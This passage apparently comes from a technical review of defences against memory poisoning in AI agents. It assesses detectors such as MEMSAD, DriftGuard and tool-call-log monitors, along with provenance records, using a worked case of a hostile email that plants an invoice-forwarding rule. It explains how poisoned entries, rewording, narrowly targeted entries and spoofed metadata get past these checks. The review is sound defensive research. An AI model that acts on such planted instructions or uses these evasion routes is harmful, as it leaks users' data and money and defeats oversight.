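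*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from its own adaptation of A-MemGuard. Across three attacks and three benchmarks, the adaptation cut attack success rates from between 20% and 77% to between 7% and 14%, and the agents completed more of their tasks. One of the attacks used three poisoned memories per task, and the agent retrieved four at a time, so most of the retrieved memories may often have been poisoned. The check still helped, perhaps because that attack consisted of explicit commands.

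A consensus check probably works better when an agent's memory store holds many records of similar past tasks than when it holds policies that each cover a different matter. Operators can only find out how the check will perform on their own store by running it on a copy and counting how many genuine entries it removes.

### Comparing an entry with past queries

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) compares each new memory entry with users' recent queries. A poisoned entry has to resemble the queries it targets, or the system won't retrieve it, and that resemblance may make it detectable.

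It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score of a candidate entry c is

s(c) = ½ × (highest similarity to any recent query) + ½ × (average similarity to all recent queries)

MEMSAD sets its threshold by computing the same score for a reference set of harmless entries. It rejects c if s(c) is greater than μ + 2σ, where μ is the mean of those scores and σ is their standard deviation.

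Gowda proves that any small, continuous shift in an entry's vector that lowers the highest-similarity part of the score also lowers the entry's similarity to the query it most resembles. An attacker who gradually shifts an entry to evade the detector therefore makes the agent less likely to retrieve it. But text doesn't change continuously, and Gowda shows that rewording gets around this guarantee. For InjecMEM, an attack that plants its entries in a single interaction, rewording cut the share of entries that MEMSAD caught from 20% to zero, and the agent retrieved the entries as often as before.

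MEMSAD's results were modest even without rewording. In the main experiment, on a memory of 1,000 synthetic entries, it caught 40% of MINJA entries and no AgentPoison entries. It caught all the AgentPoison entries when Gowda calibrated it on queries containing the attack's trigger, but an operator would not normally know the trigger in advance. MEMSAD raised no false alarms on harmless entries, with an upper confidence limit of 0.4%. Real memories may be harder to screen, because a useful memory also resembles the queries it is meant to help with. In the invoice case, m97 could well score as high as m412.

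Gowda combined several checks and caught every attack with no false alarms. One check is a hidden watermark that the software adds to every legitimate entry as it writes it, so an entry without the mark stands out. This should work well against someone who edits the store directly, but it would not help with m412, which the agent's own memory manager would have marked as legitimate. Gowda acknowledges that watermarking fails silently when the agent stores entries automatically.

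### Entries that surface for many queries

Ahad and colleagues propose a monitor that ignores an entry's text and checks how many agents retrieve it. Their system has three agents, and a false policy affects all of them only if each agent's query retrieves it. They expect at most one agent to retrieve a genuine policy document.

The monitor gives each entry m a score called wide retrieval coverage, or WRC. Each pair of query types contributes the distance between the two queries if the system retrieves m for both, and zero if it does not. The score is the average over all pairs:

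WRC(m) = average over pairs (qᵢ, qⱼ) of distance(qᵢ, qⱼ) × [1 if m comes up for both, otherwise 0]

The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so an entry retrieved for very different queries scores high, and one retrieved for a single type of query scores zero.

In the study, 18 poisoned entries scored between 1.48 and 1.54, and eight harmless documents all scored zero. The study reports perfect separation at a threshold of 1.4848, but this threshold was set just below the lowest poisoned score in the same data and has not been tested on new entries. Eight documents are also too few to represent a real memory store. A harmless note about the company's legal name or preferred language could be relevant to almost every query and would score high.

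The reported scores also can't come from the published formula. With three queries, the average distance cannot exceed 1.5, because the three pairwise cosine similarities always add up to at least −1.5, yet the financial entries scored 1.544. Perhaps the software adds up the distances instead of averaging them. This wouldn't change which entries come up for several queries, but an operator would need to find out what the scores measure before reusing the threshold.

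The more ambitious claim is that an attacker can't evade the monitor without weakening the attack. Ahad and colleagues made 25 narrower variants of five poisoned entries, and the eleven that fell below the monitor's threshold all lost their effect. This is some evidence that it is hard to narrow an entry enough to evade the monitor while keeping its effect. However, all the variants came from entries meant to reach three agents, so the test didn't cover attacks designed from the start to target a single query.

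The claim does not hold for an entry aimed at one rare query. Entry m412, for example, only has to surface when the user sends an invoice. An entry like this can have a WRC of zero, the same as every harmless document in the test, so no threshold can separate them. The low score does not weaken the attack, because the attacker does not need the entry to surface for other queries.

The claim looks stronger than it is partly because of how the study measures success. Its attack success rate is the share of the three agents' outputs that contain the forbidden identifier. An entry that corrupts one agent's output every time but never affects the others counts as 33% successful, even if that output was the attacker's only target. Narrowing an entry therefore lowers its measured success almost by definition. About a quarter of the entries that worked in the main experiment raised the rate by only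 these 33 percentage points.

Existing attacks are narrow in this sense. AgentPoison entries respond to a trigger in the query, and MINJA targets questions about a chosen victim. The monitor paper concedes that several narrow entries, each aimed at a different agent, could together escape the monitor. MEMSAD has a related weakness because its guarantee assumes that the targeted query is in the recent history and is not unusual. If a user asks only once a year about changing bank details, a poisoned entry on that subject may resemble nothing in the history.

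The monitor could still help find entries with broad influence. A reviewer with limited time might begin with the entries that affect the most tasks. A low score should not count as a sign that an entry is safe.

### Predicting what an entry will do

Pan and colleagues argue that how suspicious a memory looks is often a poor guide to whether it causes harm. They illustrate this with an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories. One is harmless but oddly worded and highly relevant to the query. Another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. A filter that scores wording or relevance would flag the odd record, but only neutralising the routine one stops the leak.

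The direct way to find the harmful memory is to rerun the task with each memory neutralised in turn, but that is too slow to do while a user waits. DriftGuard instead runs these replays in advance and trains a smaller model to predict their results.

To create the training data, the system stops the agent just before an action and runs the rest of the task twice from the same state. One run keeps all the memories as they are. In the other, a language model has rewritten one memory to remove suspected harmful instructions while keeping its ordinary facts. The system repeats this comparison three times for each memory and takes a majority vote on four questions:

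- Did the agent's next action change in its tool, its arguments or its order of steps?
- Did a successful attack stop succeeding?
- Did a policy violation disappear?
- Did a task that had failed now succeed?

A seven-billion-parameter model then learns to predict the four answers from the information available before the action: the task, its requirements, the steps so far, the memory in question and the other retrieved memories. In use, it gives each retrieved memory four probabilities, and the highest becomes the memory's risk score. If the score reaches a set threshold, a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrites the memory before the agent receives it.

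Pan and colleagues measure detection mainly by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. To compute it, one ranks all memories by risk score and moves a threshold down the list. At each threshold, recall is the share of harmful memories that rank above it, and precision is the share of memories above it that are harmful. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores about the base rate, the share of all memories that are harmful, because its precision is about the same at every threshold.

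The base rate was 4.1% on MPBench, the benchmark by Dash and colleagues, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. The table compares DriftGuard with general-purpose language models that received the same information and some labelled examples. The last two columns show precision, calculated from the recall that Pan and colleagues report at a false-positive rate of 10%.

| Detector | AUPRC | Recall at 10% false positives | Precision if 4.1% are harmful | Precision if 0.1% are harmful |
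|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.04 | 10% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 31% | 12% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.11 | 35% | 13% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.13 | 40% | 15% | 0.4% |
| DriftGuard | 0.24 | 55% | 19% | 0.5% |

DriftGuard is clearly the best of these, and its AUPRC is about six times that of chance. For DriftGuard on the benchmark, the precision works out as

(0.55 × 0.041) / (0.55 × 0.041 + 0.10 × 0.959) ≈ 19%

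About four in five flags would therefore be false alarms. If only one memory in 1,000 is harmful, precision falls to about 0.5%. In 100,000 retrieved memories, DriftGuard would catch about 55 of the 100 harmful ones, miss 45 and flag 9,990 harmless ones. For half of its flags to be correct at that base rate, DriftGuard would have to cut its false-positive rate from 10% to about 0.055% with no loss of recall.

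A 10% false-positive rate per memory also means a higher rate per retrieval, because the agent retrieves several memories at once. With four harmless memories and independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. An assistant that asked the user to confirm every flagged memory would interrupt about a third of these retrievals, and most users would soon stop reading the questions.

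DriftGuard does better on the other two benchmarks, with an AUPRC of 0.50 on MINJA and 0.61 on AgentPoison. Harmful memories are more common in both, which by itself raises AUPRC, but DriftGuard also ranks them better. MPBench is more informative for an operator because it covers six classes of attack, including false facts in ordinary wording.

The figures also depend on the agent's model. On the same benchmark, 2.7% of memories caused harm with Gemma-4-12B and 4.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna. A false memory that one model follows may have no effect on another. An operator who changes the agent's model may therefore need new replays, or at least a new threshold. Deshmukh and Das object in *MemShield* that existing defences lack a limit on false positives that still holds after such a change.

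### From detection to defence

DriftGuard's results as a defence look much better than its detection scores. Pan and colleagues tested it against three attacks: explicit commands to override the task, forged records of past tasks, and dormant entries triggered by a certain topic. They ran each attack on three benchmarks, and the table gives the lowest and highest results across the nine combinations. SMSR is a defence that repeatedly changes the set of retrieved memories and checks whether the agent's action stays the same. The auditor is GPT-5.6 Sol, which reads and scores each memory directly.

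| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% to 77.4% | 11.5% to 59.5% | none |
| SMSR | 14.8% to 52.7% | 24.3% to 60.7% | 17.2 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | 8.6% to 20.2% | 39.5% to 62.2% | 8.5 s |
| A-MemGuard (adapted) | 7.0% to 13.7% | 42.7% to 63.5% | 6.2 s |
| DriftGuard | 3.3% to 6.2% | 53.1% to 77.3% | 1.5 s |

One reason for the difference is that poison was far more common in these tests. In the training data for the three benchmarks, neutralising a memory stopped an attack in 18% to 22% of cases. A detector with 55% recall and a 10% false positive rate has a precision of 58% if one memory in five is harmful, but 0.5% if one in 1,000 is.

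The evaluation also favored DriftGuard, because Pan and colleagues trained it on other tasks from the same benchmarks and tuned its threshold separately for each. They acknowledge that it may not remain safe in new settings or against new attacks.

DriftGuard rewrites a flagged memory instead of deleting it, so a false alarm may do little harm if the useful content survives. This allows very low thresholds, between 0.033 and 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when Pan and colleagues moved the threshold close to zero, so that the system rewrote nearly every memory, the share of completed tasks collapsed.

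Rewriting works best when the harmful part is easy to tell apart from the rest. In one published example, a memory contains a genuine transaction number and a rule to substitute a different one, and the rewriting model removes the rule. Entry m412 has no separate harmful part, so the model would have to decide whether the forwarding preference is genuine. It would have no more information than the classifiers had, because it receives only the memory and an instruction to remove malicious content and keep harmless facts.

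Operators may benefit most from matching the response to the harm a mistake could do. Rewriting or setting aside a doubtful memory about formatting does little damage if the flag is wrong. If a memory would change who receives money or documents, it makes more sense to confirm it with the user through a separate channel, even when its risk score is low. Such memories should be rare enough for people to check each one carefully.

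### Entries that are harmless alone

All these methods assume that a particular entry is bad, which fails when the harm comes from a combination of entries. Suppose one memory identifies an address as a client's billing desk, and another records that the client's billing desk receives copies of invoices. Each is harmless alone, but together they lead the agent to send copies of invoices to that address. Pan and colleagues cite recent work on attacks that split their content into fragments in this way.

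A check at the write step is poorly suited to detecting this because the second memory may not exist yet when the first arrives. Later, there are too many possible combinations to examine, since a store of 200 entries contains 19,900 pairs. Retrieval greatly reduces the number to check. Four retrieved memories have only 15 non-empty combinations, including the four single memories.

DriftGuard runs at retrieval and has access to the other retrieved memories, but its training labels come from neutralising one memory at a time, which Pan and colleagues name as a limitation. The method may still work in the billing-desk example, because neutralising either memory breaks the chain. It has more trouble with duplicates, such as m412 and a later record of the forwarded invoice. Neutralising one changes nothing in the replay, so each would get a harmless label in the training data.

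The trained model may partly overcome this. In the transaction example, three of the four retrieved memories were poisoned, and DriftGuard scored them 0.41, 0.33 and 0.20, all well above its threshold of 0.033, presumably because it had learned from other cases what such memories look like. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the authors chose it.

An entry can also become harmful when circumstances change. "The user approves routine invoices without review" may be true and harmless while the agent can only draft payments. If the operator later gives the agent a tool that sends them, the agent could treat the same entry as permission to pay invoices without asking, which the user never considered. Even if a check was right to approve the entry when it was written, it is worth screening stored entries again whenever an agent gains new tools or permissions.

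DriftGuard's performance seems to depend heavily on the record of the agent's steps so far. When Pan and colleagues removed that record from the model's input, AUPRC on MPBench fell from 0.24 to 0.14, about the same as Claude Opus 5's score. When they shuffled the record instead, AUPRC fell to 0.09.

This kind of screening is harder for agents with implicit retrieval. HERMES loads its memory snapshot before the user's first request, so a check at that point can't take the task into account. The operator could run the check after the first request, but it would then have to score the whole snapshot instead of a few retrieved entries. With 200 harmless entries and a false-positive rate of 10%, it would flag about 20 of them in every session.

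## Watching the agent's tool calls for signs of poisoning

A detector can also examine the agent's actions instead of the text in its memory. Agent software usually keeps a log of tool calls, and some attacks should leave a recognisable sequence there, such as a memory lookup followed by an email. This seems promising for entries like m412, because even a false preference in ordinary wording has to lead to an action before it does harm. *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues) describes a similar shift in agents generally, from unsafe text to unsafe sequences of steps.

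*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026), an unreviewed single-author preprint, tests the idea in detail. In one common design, a memory lookup came before the harmful action in every successful attack. But harmless sessions contain the same sequence so often that Leong now advises against using it alone as a detector.

### Why a lookup has to come first

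In the main attack, the agent reads a document containing a hostile rule and saves the rule to memory. In a later session the user asks for a routine email, and the agent follows the rule and sends the email to the attacker's address. The detector receives only the names, order and times of the tool calls, not the memory entries, messages or recipients.

Suppose the address exists only in memory, and the agent can read memory only through logged tool calls. The agent must look up the address before using it, so every successful attack must contain a lookup followed by a send. Leong calls the deciding property retrieval observability, meaning whether a memory read produces a logged tool call.

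The preprint expresses this as a graph. Its nodes are writes, retrievals, processing steps and actions, and an edge joins two nodes if the output of one is an input to the other. A log is certain to contain the retrieval only if the following condition holds:

for every path from the stored address to the action, at least one retrieval on that path is logged

A single unlogged route breaks the guarantee. Even when every route is logged, the log contains only the nodes and their order. It can show that the agent looked something up and then sent an email, but not whether the email used what the agent found.

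### No violations in 289 attacks

Leong checked the prediction in eight combinations of model, memory tool and harmful action. None of the 289 successful attacks broke the rule, but the upper bounds in the table are still fairly high.

| Memory tool and action | Model | Successful attacks | Distinct configurations | Upper bound on violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup by name, email | GPT-4.1 | 28 | 14 | 21.5% |
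| Lookup by name, email | GPT-4o | 30 | 14 | 21.5% |
| Lookup by name, email | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 12 | 24.3% |
| Lookup by name, email | Qwen2.5 32B | 24 | 7 | 35.4% |
| Search by meaning, email | GPT-4.1 | 33 | 14 | 21.5% |
| Search by meaning, email | GPT-4o | 43 | 13 | 22.8% |
| Lookup by name, document sharing | GPT-4.1 | 50 | 28 | 12.1% |
| Lookup by name, document sharing | GPT-4o | 62 | 33 | 10.4% |

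The bounds are high because many of the attacks were near-copies of each other. A configuration is one combination of details such as the cover task, the wording of the request and the attacker's address. The tests ran the same configuration several times with the model's randomness turned down to zero, so the repeats often gave identical results. Leong therefore counts configurations instead of attacks. With no violations in n configurations, the upper end of the 95% interval is

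3.84 / (n + 3.84)

where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. For the 43 attacks on GPT-4o with search by meaning, counting every attack separately would give an upper bound of 8.2%, while counting the 13 configurations gives 22.8%. It would take 35 configurations to get below 10%, which was the target Leong had registered before collecting the data. No single cell reached it.

The configurations add up to 135 across the cells, but only 87 are distinct because different models received some of the same ones. Treating all 87 as independent would give a bound of about 4%, which is too optimistic because the cells also share models and test software. Combining the two document-sharing cells gives a bound of 9.9%, but Leong chose to combine them after seeing the data and does not count the result as meeting the target.

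These bounds have limited value because the rule follows almost by definition from the assumptions. The tests mainly show that the test software had no unlogged route to the address. Leong's 289 attacks don't show this for other systems, so operators need to establish it for their own. The address might also appear in the system prompt, or the agent might guess it from the name of an entry. The test requests also told the agent to check its stored policies, which made a lookup more likely.

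### When the software supplies the memory

The sequence disappears with implicit retrieval. Leong simulated this by placing the attacker's address in the agent's context instead of its memory store. In 28 of 40 successful attacks on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and in 28 of 30 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent acted without first retrieving any stored value. In most of the remaining attacks, it looked up unrelated facts before sending, so the sequence appeared by coincidence.

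Another test used a real similarity search over 30 ordinary records and one poisoned rule, and the software inserted the four closest matches into the prompt. The agent had no tool for searching memory, so no trial could have left a retrieval call in the log. Attacks succeeded in 33 of 40 trials with GPT-4.1 and 20 of 40 with GPT-4o.

Leong also built a version of MINJA, the query-only attack. When GPT-4.1 had to search for past cases itself, a logged call returned the poisoned record in all 80 successful attacks. When the software supplied the record, no logged call returned it in any of 141. Those 141 attacks come from only nine configurations, so the upper bound on how often a logged call would return the record is about 30%.

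How often the agent followed the poisoned record depended heavily on the task. It did so in all 60 trials on meeting follow-ups, 18 of 60 on budgets and expenses, and none of 60 on compliance reports, although the software retrieved the record every time. An operator who tests a monitor on only one kind of task could easily misjudge the risk.

Leong first thought that agents skipped the lookup because the address was already in context. A follow-up test with Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted this. The test had two sets of 108 sessions. The address was in context in all of them, but it was also in memory in only one set. The agent retrieved it from memory in every session of that set and in no session of the other. GPT-4.1 gave the same result, although for some of its sessions it is unclear from the log whether the lookup finished before the agent chose its next step.

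This is mildly encouraging for agents that have both implicit retrieval and a memory tool for the same store, because they may look up the poisoned entry again and leave a trace. But every request in this test told the agent to consult its memory, and a user who asks the agent to send an invoice will rarely add that.

Many memory systems would leave no such trace. Yang and colleagues compared five of them in a setup where the software retrieves memory before each session and updates it afterward, so the agent's own tool calls might include neither the retrieval nor the write. The same problem affects HERMES.

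Checking for memory writes instead of retrievals helps only in some designs. Leong tried a rule that flags a session if the agent saves something to memory before sending an email. The rule caught 24 of 28 implicit attacks that the retrieval rule had missed, because the agent had saved the attacker's content again. It also flagged 22 of 33 harmless sessions. When the software handled both writing and reading memory, the rule caught none of 53 attacks.

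The limitation comes from what the log records. Software can log its own retrievals as separate events, which would add the missing step. The next section explains how. Other detectors don't rely on the tool-call log. For example, MEMSAD compares entries with past queries, and a method called TRACES uses the internal representations of a second language model that observes the agent.

### The same sequence in harmless sessions

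The retrieval rule looked very accurate in its first test. It flagged 1,879 of 1,919 successful attacks (97.9%) and 40 of 601 other sessions. A trained classifier with 19 features did slightly better.

Both results are less impressive than they seem. The 601 other sessions also contained poisoned memory, but the attack failed, often because a defence blocked it. So the test compared successful attacks with failed ones and included no ordinary sessions. The classifier also learned very little, since the 2,520 sessions contained only 22 distinct combinations of feature values. A lookup table of those combinations performed just as well.

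Leong then ran 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models. The agent had to email its team a status update, and its memory contained up to five ordinary facts, such as deadlines and meeting times. The detector flagged 24.7% of the sessions in which using memory was optional and 57.6% of those in which the instructions required it. It flagged every session in which the agent retrieved a fact before sending, and no others.

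A quarter of these sessions started with an empty memory, so there was nothing to retrieve and the detector never flagged them. Excluding them raises the overall false-positive rate from 41% to 55%, which is probably a better estimate for an assistant that has been in use for months.

The invoice case shows why the rule can't separate poisoned sessions from normal ones. On an ordinary day, the agent looks up m97 to find the right invoice format and then emails the client. On 13 April, it retrieves m97 and m412 together and sends two emails. Both sessions contain a lookup followed by a send. This kind of attack requires the agent to retrieve a memory before acting, but the agent also does this in normal use.

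The detector's false-positive rate varied a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually consulted memory before emailing, and the detector flagged 76% to 100% of their harmless sessions. It flagged none of GPT-4.1's harmless sessions when the model had to look facts up by name. When GPT-4.1 had a search tool instead, it searched before the email in 33 of 40 harmless sessions. An operator therefore can't infer the false-positive rate from the model alone, and changing the memory tool could cause a detector that had raised few false alarms to flag most sessions.

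Even the lowest of the two main rates leaves very little precision. If 1% of sessions are attacks and the detector catches 98% of them, then

precision = (0.98 × 0.01) / (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.247 × 0.99) ≈ 3.85%

If one session in 100 contained an attack, the detector would catch 98 of the 100 attacks in 10,000 sessions and raise about 2,450 false alarms. At the higher false-positive rate of 57.6%, precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, would fall to 1.7%. One attack in 100 sessions is a high estimate, given that the threat analyst O'Flaherty interviewed thinks attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly. At one in 1,000, precision would be at most 0.4%.

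Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, proposes checking a detector by subtracting its flag rate on clean runs from its flag rate on faulty versions of the same runs. In one test, a language model that received only the user's request and the final reply seemed to catch 34% to 76% of faults across four types. None of those faults changed the reply, so the model received the same text for the clean runs and flagged them just as often, which made the difference zero.

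The retrieval rule flags every session in which the agent retrieves a memory and then sends an email, so it can't distinguish attacks from harmless sessions within that group.

### Adding a check on the recipient

An obvious improvement is to flag emails to outside recipients, but this also flags legitimate emails. The check appeared to separate attacks from harmless sessions perfectly because every email in the 4,160 harmless sessions went to the agent's own team. Leong then gave the agent 200 legitimate tasks that involved emailing a client, supplier or auditor. The agent sent 129 of these emails, and the check flagged all 129.

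That result was inevitable, because the check flags any outside recipient and every task had one. The combined check, which flags only emails that go outside the organisation and follow a memory lookup, gives a more informative figure. It still flagged 58 of the 129, or 45%.

The 45% applies to legitimate outside emails, not to all sessions. Suppose one harmless session in ten sends such an email and the combined check still catches 98% of attacks. The check would then flag about 4.5% of harmless sessions. Its precision would be about 18% if 1% of sessions were attacks, or 2% if 0.1% were. This would be a clear improvement for an assistant that mostly writes to colleagues. The check would help much less for one that handles invoices, because nearly all of its emails go outside.

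A narrower check might flag only recipients the user has never contacted. It would flag the address in m412 but not most clients, though new clients and suppliers would still trigger it. Leong did not test this check.

An earlier version of the preprint recommended the retrieval rule as a first filter, followed by a recipient check, and argued that this would cut the number of emails needing closer inspection by 42% to 75%. The current version withdraws the recommendation because the recipient check failed and because inspecting fewer emails does not make the remaining alarms more accurate. It also withdraws an evaluation of 965 sessions on newer models, which could not be reproduced from the released files.

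The negative result seems more reliable than the positive one. It requires only that agents often check memory before sending harmless emails, which is plausible for any assistant with a useful memory. The positive result, that a lookup always comes first, rests mainly on one researcher's simulated attacks and on assumptions that many real systems don't meet. Most of the models tested are also no longer current, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

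### Monitors that examine each step

Other monitors use more than the order of two calls. *TraceAegis* (2025) breaks an agent's work into units and runs up to two checks on a new sequence of calls. A structural check compares the order of the calls with the expected workflow. If the sequence passes, a semantic check looks for steps that do not fit together. The evaluation used a purpose-built benchmark and records from an authorised attack exercise at a technology company.

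In the invoice case, the structural check would probably find nothing wrong, since sending an invoice by email is the expected workflow. The semantic check has a better chance if it compares the two recipients with the user's request, which mentioned only the client. But users also expect an assistant to apply stored preferences without being reminded, and a check that accepts m412 as a genuine preference would accept the second email too. If the software supplies m412 implicitly, a log of the agent's calls would not show that a memory was involved.

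Mohammadi's experiment gives some reason to examine every step. A language model instructed to check each step caught every fault of the four types and flagged none of 100 clean runs (upper confidence limit 3.6%). When the same model received all the steps but was told to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and clean runs fell from 1.00 to 0.69, so the instructions mattered as well as the information.

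How far this applies to memory poisoning is uncertain. The experiment used a scripted customer-support desk, and the faults were single wrong steps inserted into correct runs. A poisoned agent's steps may all be reasonable given what it remembers, so a judge with the same memory would have little reason to flag them.

### Attacks that develop over several sessions

The Calgary study of 2,614 simulated attack sequences found that attacks using slow drift or delayed triggers are hard to recognise in any one session. It also covered chain poisoning and policy rewriting.

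In a fuller account that Stuff republished, one of the researchers describes behaviour that looked more concerning at one stage and less concerning at the next, before the attack took effect. A monitor that closes a case after a few normal sessions could therefore discard the only early warning. But if it keeps cases open longer, false alarms build up along with the real ones.

The account is good evidence that a single check can miss an attack. But it gives no detection rates and mentions only attack sequences, so it does not establish that a monitor covering many sessions would be accurate enough to use.

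Memory changes an agent's behaviour even without an attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested agents with eight memory designs after different amounts of ordinary use, and found that violations caused by memory became more common over time. It used the same test tasks throughout, so a change in the tasks could not explain the result. A monitor that flags any gradual change would therefore also flag some agents that had not been poisoned. An operator can detect drift by repeating fixed test tasks, but would still have to find out whether poisoning caused it.

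### What the tool-call log is still good for

After an incident, the log can help an investigator narrow down how the attack worked. Suppose an agent has sent a file to an unknown address. If all memory reads go through a logged tool and the log shows no lookup before the send, the address did not come from memory in that session. The investigator can then focus on what the agent read that day. If the operator isn't sure every read is logged, implicit retrieval may still have supplied the address.

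A memory lookup before the send is much weaker evidence. The agent could have read a poisoned entry, so the entries it read are worth examining first, but the lookup does not show that any of them was false or affected the action.

The names of the calls can mislead an investigator about what the agent read. In Leong's follow-up test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent tried to retrieve a stored value in 15 of the 108 sessions where the attacker's address was missing from memory. In ten of them it retrieved only unrelated facts, and in four it asked for entries that did not exist. In the remaining session, the agent had copied the address from its context into memory and then read it back. A log of call names would show a lookup in all 15 sessions, so an investigator also needs to know what each call returned.

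Before an incident, monitoring tool calls is most useful for deciding when the agent should ask for approval. Even a monitor that is poor at detecting malice can pick out actions worth asking the user about, because the user may know immediately whether they are right. If the agent is about to email an outside address after reading memory, the software can hold the message and ask whether the recipient is correct. The question should include the address and, if possible, the stored entry it came from. On 13 April, this would have given the user a chance to stop the second email and find m412.

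The software needs to ask the user few questions. If an assistant sends 40 legitimate outside emails a week and the combined check flags 45% of them, the user gets 18 questions a week and will probably start approving them without reading. Asking only about new recipients, payments and confidential files would reduce the number considerably. The software should also not treat an approval as permanent, since one careless "yes" would otherwise let every later invoice go to the attacker.

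With implicit retrieval, the log may contain no memory lookup, so the approval rule has to depend on the action alone. For example, it could apply to any first email to a new outside address. This requires approval more often than the combined check would, but it also covers attacks in which the hostile address never passed through memory.

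## Recording where a memory came from

A monitor that prompts the user about an unfamiliar recipient is more useful if it can show where the address came from. In the invoice case it can't, because the source field of m412 contains only "session 118" and the agent read forty emails in that session. With a fuller provenance record, an investigator could trace the second email of 13 April to one message on 2 March.

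Such a record can establish where an entry came from and whether anyone has changed it since, but not that the entry was true. In many current systems it would also have gaps, because the software never records the source or loses it when summarising and merging entries.

### What a record should contain

*Agent Memory Poisoning Survives the Session*, an unsigned practitioner's post on trackr.live, gives a sensible minimum to record for each memory write: the entry's ID, its session and user, a hash of its content, and the type of source (user input, tool output, retrieved document or the agent's own inference). It also recommends recording a trust level, since a fact from an internal read-only database carries less risk than one from a web page.

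An investigator needs more than this. The table gives a full record for m412, with invented values for details missing from the earlier log.

| Field | Record for m412 |
|---|---|
| Content | "User wants outgoing invoices forwarded to an outside billing address" |
| Content hash | SHA-256 value beginning 9f3a |
| Time of writing | 2 March, 10:42 |
| Session and user | Session 118, user 27 |
| Writing component | Memory manager, version 3.1, under its standing policy to save preferences |
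| Source type and trust | Tool output, external |
| Source item | Forty emails in the session; the outside address appears only in message 31 |
| Parent entries | None |
| Edits | 19 March: memory manager adds a link to m97; text unchanged |
| Retrievals | 13 April, session 164: software places m97 and m412 in the prompt |
| Derived entries | m430, 13 April: record of the completed invoice task |

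The source item is the hardest field to fill in. The software can record which forty emails it gave the memory manager, but not which of them led to the sentence in m412. Listing all forty is accurate but barely helps. Asking the model to name the responsible email narrows the list, but the model may name the wrong one. In this case, a text search identifies the email because only one contains the address. A false claim with no distinctive string, such as that invoices under €5,000 no longer need a second approval, would be harder to trace.

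Recording which component wrote each entry is easy and can save a lot of work. If version 3.1 of the memory manager turns out to store instructions from emails as user preferences, the operator can list every entry that version wrote.

Each retrieval event should include the entry's hash as well as its ID. Entries change, so an investigator who has only the ID may find the current text instead of the text the agent received on 13 April. A complete list of retrieved entries also provides the set R(q, M). Tan and colleagues found that systems do not always log this set.

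According to a trackr.live post, the popular memory software Mem0 and Letta can store metadata that the application passes to them, but neither automatically distinguishes a fact the user typed from one the agent took from a tool result. The post covers releases from 2025, so this may have changed.

### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A provenance record is only useful as evidence if nobody could have changed it unnoticed. The simplest protection is a content hash, as in OWASP's Agent Memory Guard. If the content and the hash later don't match, one of them has changed. But anyone who can edit the text in a database row can usually replace a hash in the same row, so trackr.live advises against relying on a checksum there. The hash should be stored separately, with its own access rights. It should also cover the metadata, or someone could relabel an external entry as internal without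 changing its text.

A digital signature works even if it is stored next to the entry. The memory software signs the text and metadata with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attacker who can only edit the database can't produce a valid signature for altered text, but could still delete the entry or restore an older version with its valid signature.

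An append-only log makes deletions and replacements visible too. Each event in the log includes the hash of the event before it. If eₖ is the k-th event and H is the hash function, then

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ)

Changing event 5 changes h₅ and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all of them, so the operator regularly sends the latest hash to a separate system. If the operator does this every hour, an attacker can rewrite at most the last hour of events without causing a mismatch with a saved hash.

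| Mechanism | What a passed check shows | What could still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash in a separate place | The entry is the same as when the software computed the hash | The entry was false when the software wrote it |
| Signature | Someone with the signing key approved this text and metadata | An attacker restored an older version, or controlled the software that signs |
| Append-only log with outside copies of the latest hash | Nobody has altered or removed the events that those copies cover | The software never logged an event |

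Entry m412 would pass all three checks. The agent's own memory manager wrote, signed and logged it, and nobody altered its text. The checks prove that the entry is unchanged since 2 March, but they don't show whether it was true or whether the user wanted it.

The hash and the log help distinguish a memory planted by a hostile email from one altered directly in the database. Suppose someone with database access had instead changed the address in a genuine billing preference on 10 March. The hash would no longer match, and the log would contain no edit for that day. The investigator would then look for an intruder in the database rather than a hostile email.

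### Metadata that an attacker can influence

Hashes and signatures protect metadata only after the software records it, so they also preserve any errors it already contained.

Some of the information about a memory's source comes directly from the attacker. The sender of an email chooses the display name and the subject, and the author of a document can write "approved by Finance" at the top. If the software copied the display name into the source field, m412 could appear to come from the company's own accounts department. Letting the model fill in the source field is also risky, because the hostile text can contain instructions about what to put there.

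The user's own messages aren't a fully reliable source either. The "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found open an assistant with a prefilled prompt, so the instruction to remember a company arrives in the user's turn. A system that labels everything in that turn "user input" would give the company's text the highest level of trust. The same would happen with the conditional commands in MPBench, which wait for a routine "yes", because the log would contain a real confirmation from a user who did not know what they were confirming.

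Operators can reduce these problems by having ordinary software, not the model, fill in the record from events it observes. For an email, the software can record the message ID and the result of the mail server's check of the sender's domain. Claims about the message that appear in its own text belong in a separate field. For a prefilled prompt, the assistant's software can record that the text came from a link.

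*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, makes a similar distinction. It uses "provenance origin" for how a system produces a record and "trace assurance" for how the record is protected against later changes. A record can be strong on one and weak on the other. For example, a signed log of sources has good trace assurance even if a model guessed the sources.

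### The trust laundering chain

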